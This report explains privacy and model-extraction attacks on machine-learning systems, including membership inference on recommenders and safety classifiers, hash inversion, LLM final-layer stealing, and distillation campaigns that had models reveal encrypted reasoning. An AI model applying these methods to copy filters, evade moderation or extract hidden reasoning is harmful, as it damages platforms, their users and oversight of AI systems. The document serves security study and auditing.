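Suppose Millgate shows such a list beside each article. An attacker knows that a reader has read three obscure pieces, about beekeeping, a village planning appeal and an organ recital. After an update, an article on HIV treatment rises in the lists beside all three. If an unrelated article has a 5% chance of rising in a given list, and the lists change independently, its chance of rising in all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Out of 1,000 unrelated articles, about 50 would rise in a given list, but an average of 0.125 would rise in all three.

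Real lists are not fully independent. The lists for two seasons of the same television series tend to change together because the same people watch both, so the second adds little evidence. Lists for bestsellers also provide little evidence, because thousands of people affect them. Calandrino and colleagues therefore gave more weight to obscure items and to sets of items from different genres.

On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, the attack could make 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy or six with 90%. The researchers also built a recommender much like Amazon's and ran it on Netflix film ratings, where the attack recovered 4.5% of the transactions of sufficiently active users, again with 90% accuracy. The sites may have changed in the 15 years since, but Princeton CITP's *You Might Also Like* (2011), a blog post about the study, warned that any feature that adapts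 to sensitive user actions could leak them.

Another attack uses fake accounts to try to learn the rest of a target's history. The attacker fills these accounts with the part already known. A recommender that looks for people with similar tastes may then match the fake accounts with the target and recommend the target's other items to them.

### An attack on ranked lists

Membership inference against a recommender is usually an attempt to determine whether the operator trained it on a particular person's data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) designed an attack for someone who can see only that person's history and ranked recommendations.

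The attacker first applies matrix factorisation to a separate table of ratings, which gives every item a position. The attacker then separately averages the positions of the items in the person's history and those of the recommended items, and subtracts one average from the other. Say a Millgate reader's history averages (0.1, 0.9), where the second coordinate reflects an interest in sport. Recommendations that average (0.2, 0.8) are only 0.14 away, which suggests the recommender has learned this reader's tastes. A list of the site's most popular articles might average (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.85 away.

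To learn which differences indicate membership, the attacker builds a surrogate recommender and trains it on some people but not others. The attacker knows who is in each group, so they can label every difference correctly. They then train a small neural network on these examples to distinguish members from non-members, and apply it to the real target.

The researchers tested the attack on Amazon music ratings, Last.fm listening data and MovieLens-1M film ratings. When the surrogate used the same algorithm as the target and similar data, the AUC was as high as 0.987. Using the wrong algorithm lowered the AUC on Last.fm from 0.929 to 0.827, but another mismatch raised it on MovieLens from 0.871 to 0.931.

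These scores are high partly because Zhang and colleagues gave every non-member the most popular items, so the classifier mainly had to tell a personalised list from a generic one. When they instead gave non-members a random selection from a larger pool of popular items, the attack's performance fell by more than 12%, 33% or 41%, depending on the algorithm, although the members' lists had not changed.

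In their survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), He, Chen and colleagues consider the assumption about popular items unrealistic, because some current recommenders also personalise lists for people whose data they have not trained on. They add that lists of ten items or fewer often give only a weak signal. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that needs less computation and no surrogate. It checks whether a person's recommendations are closer to their history or to the generally popular items, which an attacker can see by opening an empty account. It was more accurate than earlier attacks at low false positive rates, but it relies on the same assumption about popular items.

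Someone who can see both a person's history and their recommendations probably already knows that the person uses the service. Learning that the person's data was used for training is therefore most revealing when the training data covers a sensitive group, such as patients with a particular illness. Users could also run a membership inference test on themselves to check whether a company had trained on their data.

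### Membership and attributes

He and colleagues divide membership inference against recommenders into three levels. Attribute inference looks similar but asks something else.

| Attack | Question about a Millgate reader |
|---|---|
| User-level membership | Did Millgate train the recommender on this reader's history? |
| Interaction-level membership | Did the training data include this reader's click on an article about HIV treatment? |
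| Social-relation membership | Did the training data include a link between this reader and another? |
| Attribute inference | Is this reader likely to have HIV? |

A single click is harder to detect than a whole history because the reader's other clicks also shape the recommendations. But it can reveal much more, especially if few people click on that item.

In attribute inference, the attacker predicts a personal trait from behaviour that tends to go with it. Suppose 10% of Millgate's readers support a small party, so the odds that a given reader does are 1 to 9. A reader has opened three articles, each of which supporters are three times as likely to open as other readers. If the three choices are otherwise independent,

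new odds = 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%, so one in four readers with this pattern would not support the party. They too could suffer if someone acted on the prediction. An attacker can make similar calculations about health or sexuality. *Attacks in recommender sytems*, a set of unsigned notes, cites the real case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used people's Facebook likes to infer their traits.

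The prediction would be the same if Millgate had never trained on this reader's clicks, because the link between the articles and the party comes from other people. Deleting a reader's history and retraining the recommender would defeat a membership test, but anyone who could still see the reader's clicks could infer their politics.

### What a filter may have learned from

Millgate trains its filter on reported comments. A larger platform might also use removed posts or private messages that users submitted with abuse reports. Outsiders mostly have to guess what these datasets contain.

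Suppose a woman reports a threatening private message, and the platform adds it to the training data for its abuse filter, labeled "abusive". The sender still has the exact text, which he needs to test whether the filter was trained on it (a membership inference attack). If the test shows that it was, and she was the only recipient, he can conclude that she reported him. Leaked training data could also expose someone whose message about self-harm became an example for a filter that detects users in distress.

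There is little experimental work on this risk. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) describe *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* as the first systematic study of membership inference against safety classifiers, which are filters that check conversations with chatbots. They built filters from language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and trained them on public data, including toxic prompts, emotional-support conversations and transcripts of therapy sessions.

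Their attack is a simple form of the likelihood-ratio test. The attacker compares the probability that the target filter gives to an example's correct label with the probability from a reference filter trained on other data:

s = ln p_target − ln p_reference

For an obvious insult, the target might give a probability of 0.99 and the reference 0.98, so s is only 0.01. For an ambiguous message, the target might give 0.90 and the reference 0.50, so s is 0.59. The reference's result shows that the ambiguous message is hard to classify, so the target's high probability is probably due to having memorised the answer. Hughes and colleagues therefore used a third filter to select the most ambiguous examples and attacked only those.

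At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 19% of the training-set members among the selected conversations that showed distress. This was 3.5 times the standard attack's rate, which must have been about 5.4%, barely better than guessing. The 19% does not apply to the whole training set, since most conversations are less ambiguous.

As in the search for leaked memos, most positive results would be wrong if members were rare. If 1% of the candidates were members, only 3.7% of the flagged conversations would be members. The sender of the threat is in a better position because he has only one message to check and good reason to suspect that it was reported. If he were 50% sure beforehand, a positive result would raise that to 79% at these rates, and a negative one would lower it only to 46%.

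The filters leaked more about subjects on which people disagree. In one model, the attack's AUC was 0.74 for hate speech, compared with 0.55 to 0.69 for financial crime, drug abuse and privacy violations. Copying rare examples to enlarge the dataset also made the attack stronger. The average AUC on ambiguous examples rose by 0.11 with two copies of each and by 0.14 with four. In another test, the researchers trained filters to recognise posts from a Reddit forum about depression. The standard attack had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, while the attack on ambiguous posts reached 0.87.

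These attacks require exact probabilities, which Millgate's readers never see, and nobody ran them against a platform's live filter. But planted examples can make a filter's decisions more revealing, as with Millgate's deleted comment. In the image-classifier experiments in *Truth Serum*, planting between one and 16 mislabelled copies of a picture made membership inference 10 to 100 times as effective.

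Membership inference can also help investigators find out whether a developer trained a model on images of child sexual abuse. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), which drew on advice from people who do this work, reports that the leading tests perform poorly under the constraints these investigators face. One obvious difficulty is that they cannot freely collect illegal images to train shadow models.

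### Rebuilding pictures from their fingerprints

To find copies of known illegal images, platforms use perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a short string of numbers that works as a fingerprint of a picture. The software typically shrinks the picture to a standard size, may convert it to greyscale, and calculates the hash from features such as changes in brightness. It then compares the result with a list of hashes of known images. For a hash made of k bits, the difference between two pictures is

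difference = number of bits that differ / k

A PDQ hash, a format Meta released in 2019, has 256 bits, so two hashes that differ in 20 bits have a difference of about 0.08. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that many ordinary edits change a picture's hash by less than 0.1, while the hashes of most pairs of different pictures differ by more than 0.3.

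A perceptual hash has to preserve some information about the picture, or similar pictures would not have similar hashes. How much it preserves matters to users of Take It Down, a service from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) that helps people remove sexual images of themselves taken before they turned 18. The service calculates a PDQ hash on the user's device and shares only the hash with participating platforms. It received more than 48,000 reports in 2023. Its website assured users that nobody could recreate an image from the hash, and Microsoft has made the same claim about its PhotoDNA system.

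In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Athalye used pairs of pictures and hashes to train a neural network that turned PhotoDNA hashes into thumbnails showing rough faces and body shapes. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues extended this kind of attack to PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), using only 1,000 celebrity photographs and a graphics processor from 2015. The reconstructed faces often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape.

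Their numerical results are less impressive. They hashed the reconstructed pictures and counted how many bits matched the original hash. For PDQ the average was 54.8%. Two unrelated PDQ hashes match on about half their bits by chance, which undermines their argument that even a 50% match means recovering half of the picture's features.

Madden and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about privacy. Their reconstructions failed on a varied set of pictures and had some success only with PhotoDNA hashes of handwritten digits and faces. Nobody could have identified a person from the reconstructed faces. The researchers explain that a network trained on faces learns what faces generally look like and can fill in a typical one.

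That explanation does not cover the newest result. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) derived a mathematical description of PhotoDNA and used optimisation to recover the rough shapes in pictures from their hashes, without relying on what a neural network had learned about typical faces. PhotoDNA hashes therefore reveal something about the original picture. The evidence is weaker for PDQ, whose hashes have less than a quarter as many bits, and no study has shown that a stranger could identify a victim from a hash.

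The systems' makers have said little about reconstruction. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 but received no reply, and the website's assurance had not changed when they published. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the 2026 attacks work on the current version of PhotoDNA. The study also covered false matches and ways to avoid detection, so Microsoft may not accept the finding on reconstruction. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results from Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, but those concerned false matches and missed copies.

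An attacker would first have to obtain the hashes, for example by breaking into a platform that receives them. Deryck and colleagues warn that scanning pictures on users' devices could put large hash lists on every phone. *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter with 594 signatories, criticises a current EU proposal for leaving open whether it would allow such scanning. Apple's abandoned design encrypted the list, which would have made the hashes harder to extract.

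Hawkes and colleagues advise people to report a picture in advance only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect that someone will upload it. A blackmailer's threat to publish would meet the second condition. Because the blackmailer already has the picture, he would not need to reconstruct it from a stolen list of hashes. He could hash his copy, look for a match in the list, and learn that the victim had probably reported it.

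## Copying a model by querying it

A spammer might want a private copy of Millgate's comment filter to test messages on, and a rival news site might want one to avoid the cost of building its own. Either could try to calculate the filter's weights from its answers or train a surrogate model to imitate it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) calls the second method "functionality extraction".

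### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the right answer, from its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, errors included.

Suppose Millgate's filter misjudges 10 of 100 comments. A copy that judges all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%. A copy that makes the same 10 mistakes has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. The rival site would prefer the accurate copy, while the spammer would prefer the faithful one because it predicts what the real filter will do.

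A copy can have perfect fidelity even if its weights differ from the original's. In a common type of neural network, doubling the weights that lead into one unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every answer unchanged. An attacker cannot tell from queries which version the owner uses, so the best possible result is a copy that behaves identically on every input.

### Solving for the weights of a simple filter

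Some filters use logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a comment and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. With d features x, d weights w and a constant b,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d))

The logarithm of the odds reverses the conversion:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

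Suppose the filter considers only whether a comment contains a certain insult (x₁) and whether it contains a link (x₂).

| Test comment | (x₁, x₂) | Score | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| Insult only | (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| Link only | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | w₂ = 1 |

The attacker can now calculate the score of a comment with both features without posting it. Its log-odds are −1 + 2 + 1 = 2, which gives a score of 0.88, above Millgate's threshold of 0.8.

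In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on logistic models trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies made the same decision as the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, such an attack would have cost less than ten cents. They also copied two models in their own accounts on Amazon's live service, with 650 and 1,485 queries, each in under three minutes. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not the amount of training data, so copying a filter trained on ten million comments can take as few queries as copying one trained on a thousand.

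The equations for a neural network are nonlinear, but an attacker can still search for weights that fit the answers. Tramèr and colleagues matched a small network with 2,225 weights on more than 99.9% of inputs after 11,125 queries. Today's language models have billions of weights, and nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

A copy can also reduce the number of queries needed for an inference attack. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with about 41,000 queries and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training data. They estimated that attacking the original directly would have taken around 800,000 queries.

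### When the answer is only "visible" or "hidden"

Millgate's readers never see a score. When a comment is hidden, they learn only that its log-odds are above ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so each query gives an inequality instead of an equation. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only labels could still produce copies that matched various models on more than 99% of possible inputs, but these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

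A filter can be easier to copy if it has a third answer besides accepting or rejecting a comment. Suppose Millgate sends borderline comments to a moderator and marks them "awaiting review". *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows that this hinders attackers who already know the filter, because the filter no longer accepts comments just below the threshold. But it helps attackers who are still learning the filter, because they find out which comments are close to the threshold.

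Gaikwad compares this rule with one that picks comments for review at random. To copy the filter to within an error of ε, an attacker needs, in the worst case, a number of queries roughly proportional to 1/ε under random review, but only to log(1/ε) when the filter reviews borderline comments. For an error of 0.1%, 1/ε is 1,000 and log₂(1/ε) is about 10. The difference can disappear for ordinary linear filters, because an attacker who chooses test comments carefully can learn about as fast from "visible" and "hidden" alone.

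Detailed explanations are riskier. Gaikwad tested simple classifiers that showed the user the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. On seven tasks, including toxic-comment detection, these explanations cut the number of queries needed to copy the classifier by a factor of up to 200 compared with a published attack that used only labels. People have good reason to want to know exactly what to change in a rejected post, but a platform that tells them gives away similar information.

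### The final layer of a language model

No known method recovers all the weights of a large language model from its answers, but researchers have recovered one layer. For each prompt, the model computes a hidden state, a list of h numbers, where h is called the model's width. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, W, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

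scores = W × hidden state

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while the model's width h is only a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently. For example, a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words could turn the hidden state (a, b) into the scores a, b, a + b and a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden state | "mayor" | "road" | "vote" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
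| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

An outsider who sees only the four scores can notice that the third row equals the second minus the first. Every later row will also be a combination of the first two. The matrix therefore has two independent rows, and this number, called its rank, reveals the hidden width.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried this on open models. With Pythia 1.4B, the number of independent rows stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. Because rounding errors keep real rows from being exact combinations of one another, the researchers looked for a sharp drop in how much each additional direction contributed.

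Commercial services did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used this bias to push other tokens into the top five, then subtracted it to work out the original scores.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
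|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiments and confirmed that all five widths were correct. At its request, the researchers did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they did not extract those models' final layers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The estimate cost them less than $1,000.

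The attack left most of each model hidden. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the final layer has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the total. The attacker could not recover even that layer exactly, because mixing the columns of W together and adjusting the hidden states to compensate gives the same outputs. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. A competitor would learn the model's width but could not run a chatbot with the final layer alone.

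OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal only the probability of the token the model produced and no longer accept a bias. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return scores for the top 20 tokens. Without a bias, even 20 scores would be too few for the 2024 attack, which compares scores for the same thousands of tokens across prompts.

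### Extensions since 2024

Ellis and colleagues found a way to estimate the width without a bias. They wrote strange prompts that almost any token might follow, sampled each prompt up to a million times, and built the matrix from tokens that appeared for many prompts. They also timed the responses to long prompts. Processing time grows roughly with (number of layers) × width × (prompt length)², so an attacker who has estimated the width can estimate the number of layers.

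They tested the method on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, so a 30-billion-parameter model could appear to have 14 billion or 46 billion. The median attack used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 even at ten cents per million. The providers' changes did not close the leak completely, but they made exploiting it expensive and the results imprecise.

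Other researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity in the final layer. Nearly all current models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer, which puts the possible hidden states on a sphere and the resulting scores on a high-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who can fit this ellipse learns more about W. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates that this takes about h(h + 3)/2 complete lists of scores, or 8.4 million when the width h is 4,096. Collecting them would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Fitting the ellipse for the largest of these models would then take thousands of years with current methods.

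Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this difficulty to check whether a disputed answer came from a particular model. A company could give its model's ellipse to a trusted third party, which would check whether the answer's scores lie on it. Outsiders could not easily fake such scores. This could help someone who sues over a harmful answer that the company denies its model produced. However, the check needs token probabilities, and a screenshot of a chatbot's answer shows only the text.

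Queries may not provide enough information to recover the weights below the final layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes a toy model with a layer of 2,048 weights, 1,792 of which could vary without changing any output because no possible input used them. A real model may have a smaller share of weights that can vary this way. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves results more favorable to an attacker, but only for simplified versions of the attention layers that language models use.

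### Training an imitation

An attacker who only wants a model that behaves like the original can use the original's answers as labels to train a surrogate, without solving any equations. Competitors have used the same method on a much larger scale to copy commercial chatbots.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested this on text classifiers built from the language model BERT. The attacker had none of the original classifier's training data, only the public version of BERT and a source of text. One classifier labelled sentences as positive or negative and was right 93.1% of the time. Each copy in the table used 67,349 queries, which would have cost about $62 at Google's prices.

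| Texts sent | Answers received | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Probabilities | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Labels only | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Random words | Probabilities | 90.1% | 92.8% |

Hiding the probabilities made little difference here, unlike in the attacks that solve equations. With a tenth as many Wikipedia queries, which cost about $6, the copy was still 89.6% accurate. *MeaeQ* (2023) needs even fewer queries because it selects public sentences relevant to the classifier's task. Harder tasks need more queries. A copy of a classifier that answered yes-or-no questions about a passage agreed with the original 72.5% of the time after 9,427 queries, and 84.7% of the time after 50 times as many, which cost about $516.

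The sentiment results also show how many errors the best copy shared with the original. With two possible labels, the classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

share both wrong = (agreement + 1 − accuracy of original − accuracy of copy) / 2

This gives (0.949 + 1 − 0.931 − 0.914) / 2, so both models were wrong on 5.2% of sentences. The original was wrong on 6.9%, so the copy repeated about three-quarters of the original's errors. Some of these errors were probably on sentences that are hard for any classifier to label.

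Randomness in training also limits fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained classifiers on the same pictures of clothing and changed only the random choices, such as the order of the examples. The classifiers agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but only 67.1% of pictures altered to cause errors. A surrogate may therefore be least reliable on the unusual inputs that interest someone trying to evade a filter.

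None of these experiments copied a platform's live moderation filter, for which a high agreement rate would be weaker evidence of a good copy. If Millgate's filter hides 5% of comments, a model that never hides anything agrees with it 95% of the time, slightly more often than the best copy in the table. A useful test would measure agreement separately on the comments that the original hides.

A good surrogate would let an attacker study the filter's errors offline, but making one through Millgate's comment section would be slow. The attacker would have to post tens of thousands of comments where readers and moderators could see them. Some of those comments would enter the training data, and the filter changes every week, so the copy would start to go out of date before it was finished.

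### Copying a recommender

A recommender usually returns a ranked list without scores, but an attacker can still learn about the model from the order. In matrix factorisation, an account at position p sees article A above article B when p · q_A is greater than p · q_B, where q_A and q_B are the articles' vectors. If the first coordinate represents politics and the second sport, an attacker's account at (0, 1) gets a list ranked by the articles' sport coordinate, and an account at (1, 0) gets one ranked by their politics coordinate. A list of 20 articles gives 19 comparisons between neighbours and shows that every eligible article left out scored no higher than the twentieth.

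*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) turns such lists into training data for a surrogate model. The attacker invents sequences of items that a user might have chosen, records what the recommender suggests next, and trains the surrogate to rank items in the same order. The attacker can then see the surrogate's scores for every item, which the original recommender doesn't show. *LLM4MEA* (2025) does the same but uses a language model to invent the sequences.

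The poisoning attacks on recommenders described earlier relied on surrogates built from data the attacker had. An attacker without such data could use extraction to build a surrogate. On a site like Millgate, however, the attacker would need accounts to click the articles in each invented history. Those clicks would become training data, so copying the model could slightly change its recommendations.

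### Auditing by query

Researchers use the same kind of access to check systems whose owners do not let outsiders inspect them. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits five commercial moderation services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. It reports that they are too strict with some text about particular groups and too lenient with other text. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) examines the fairness and robustness of four services, including three from the first audit.

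The results depend on the threshold the auditor chooses. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* counts a comment as unsafe if Google's Perspective service gives it a score of at least 0.5 in any category. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested Perspective and two OpenAI models on reader comments from German newspapers, cites a recommended threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 for research. A comment that scored 0.6 would count as unsafe under the first threshold but not the second. A newspaper that uses the service may have chosen a different threshold, so auditing the scores alone does not show which comments it hides from readers.

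Limits meant to slow down copying also slow down auditors. *Digital Guardians* had to pause between requests to stay within Perspective's quota. Auditing a platform's internal filter is harder still, because outsiders can test it only by posting. Realistic tests of a hate-speech filter would put hateful posts in front of real people, at least until the filter or a moderator removed them.

An audit also depends on the service staying available and unchanged. Google's Jigsaw unit has announced the closure of Perspective, which researchers have long used to measure toxicity, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons from the loss. A surrogate trained on a service's saved answers could partly replace it, though researchers would have to measure the surrogate's fidelity while the original was still running. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) describe a way to detect certain changes to a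 language model from its output scores, which auditors could use to learn when their earlier results might no longer apply.

### When a platform publishes its algorithm

Community Notes has little left to extract because X publishes its scoring code and ratings. Anyone can recalculate the scores without sending a query. "Publishing the algorithm" can reveal much less about a system with learned weights, as the options for Millgate's filter show.

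| What Millgate publishes | What an outsider could still learn from queries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The filter's behaviour and, if it is simple enough, its weights |
| The code and list of features | The weights, more easily than before |
| The code and training data | Small differences between the real filter and a retrained one |
| The code and weights | Whether the live filter matches the published one |

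Publishing only the code helps an attacker, who then knows how many unknowns to solve for, but the public still can't check how the filter treats a given comment. Publishing the weights too lets anyone check, but it also makes copying the filter trivial and lets spammers test messages offline without first reconstructing it from queries.

Queries are still useful after full publication because a platform could run a different version or add unpublished rules. If a share p of the live filter's decisions differed from those of the published one, n randomly chosen test comments would reveal at least one difference with probability

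1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing 300 comments would detect a 1% difference with a probability of about 95%. Krishna and colleagues used far more queries, 67,349, to copy a sentiment classifier, so a platform could let outsiders verify its filter without allowing enough queries to copy one it kept secret.

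## Large-scale copying of commercial language models

Krishna and colleagues needed 67,349 queries to copy a sentiment classifier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models between May and July 2026, and that Alibaba used the results to train its own Qwen models. The method is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

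### From prompts to a student

The copier first chooses prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as writing code or analysing data. A single prompt of this kind looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full. The request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

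The copier then collects answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it reports that the copiers used resellers and fake accounts. It also accuses two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of forwarding some of their customers' questions to Claude, presenting Claude's replies as their own models' work and saving exchanges for training. The customers apparently didn't know, and some of their messages contained passwords and personal data. A copier can also buy saved conversations. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime did this.

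The copier then cleans the data, discarding duplicates, broken answers and refusals, and can test code by running it. Anthropic says that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up.

Finally, the copier trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers, as in any post-training. The loss has one term for each token of the teacher's answer, and training lowers it by making the student more likely to write those tokens. A company that distils its own model can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible token. Outsiders rarely see those probabilities.

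The teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a checklist. A developer can use such scores to train its own model by having it write several answers to each question and adjusting its weights to favour those with high scores.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

Suppose someone asks whether a council vote was valid. The council needs eight members present, nine attended, and three left before the vote. The teacher's final answer is "no", which is one token. A student trained on many such answers could lower its loss by learning that the answer to questions about disputed votes is usually "no". If the teacher also writes that nine minus three is six, and that six is fewer than eight, the student has to learn to predict those steps. An explanation of 200 tokens adds 200 terms to the loss, and from some of them the student learns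 a method that also works on other subjects.

Companies therefore hide much of their models' reasoning. Some services show a summary, while others return the reasoning as an encrypted block. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the user's software sends this block back with the next message so that the provider doesn't have to store it. In July 2026, operators copied such blocks from one OpenAI conversation into another and asked the model to write out the contents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, stresses that the operators did not break the encryption itself.

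Independent researchers found a related weakness in services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The attack stopped working after they reported it. Their test supports OpenAI's account of the method but is not evidence of who used it.

### The record and its sources

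Most of the public record comes from the companies that own the copied models and from the US government. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* relays Google's report of a campaign against its Gemini model. That same week, in February, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The White House made a similar charge against "foreign entities, principally based in China" in a memorandum of 23 April, which the US think tank CNAS (2026) quotes with approval. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

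| Date in 2026 | Who asserts it | Whom they accuse | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Companies and researchers | More than 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024 |
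| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | More than 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | More than 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
| September | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 requests in two days; 15,000 users in a wider cluster |

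These figures do not show how much training data each firm obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the customer exchanges it forwarded, so 23 million is not the number of training examples. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges in the February total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three firms, for only 150,000, or less than 1%.

Anthropic described the kinds of evidence behind its February accusations but did not publish the underlying data. It said that groups of accounts shared payment methods, details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of one campaign fitted MiniMax's public product plans. OpenAI disclosed less. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to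 share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also did not say how often the extraction succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been released early that year. Data from the two models could have been used to train later updates, but not the original R1. The mistake does not disprove the wider charge of copying, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

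### Replies and doubts

Moonshot denied in July, before the September allegations about forwarded customer requests, that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, who had not read the US reports, credited the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

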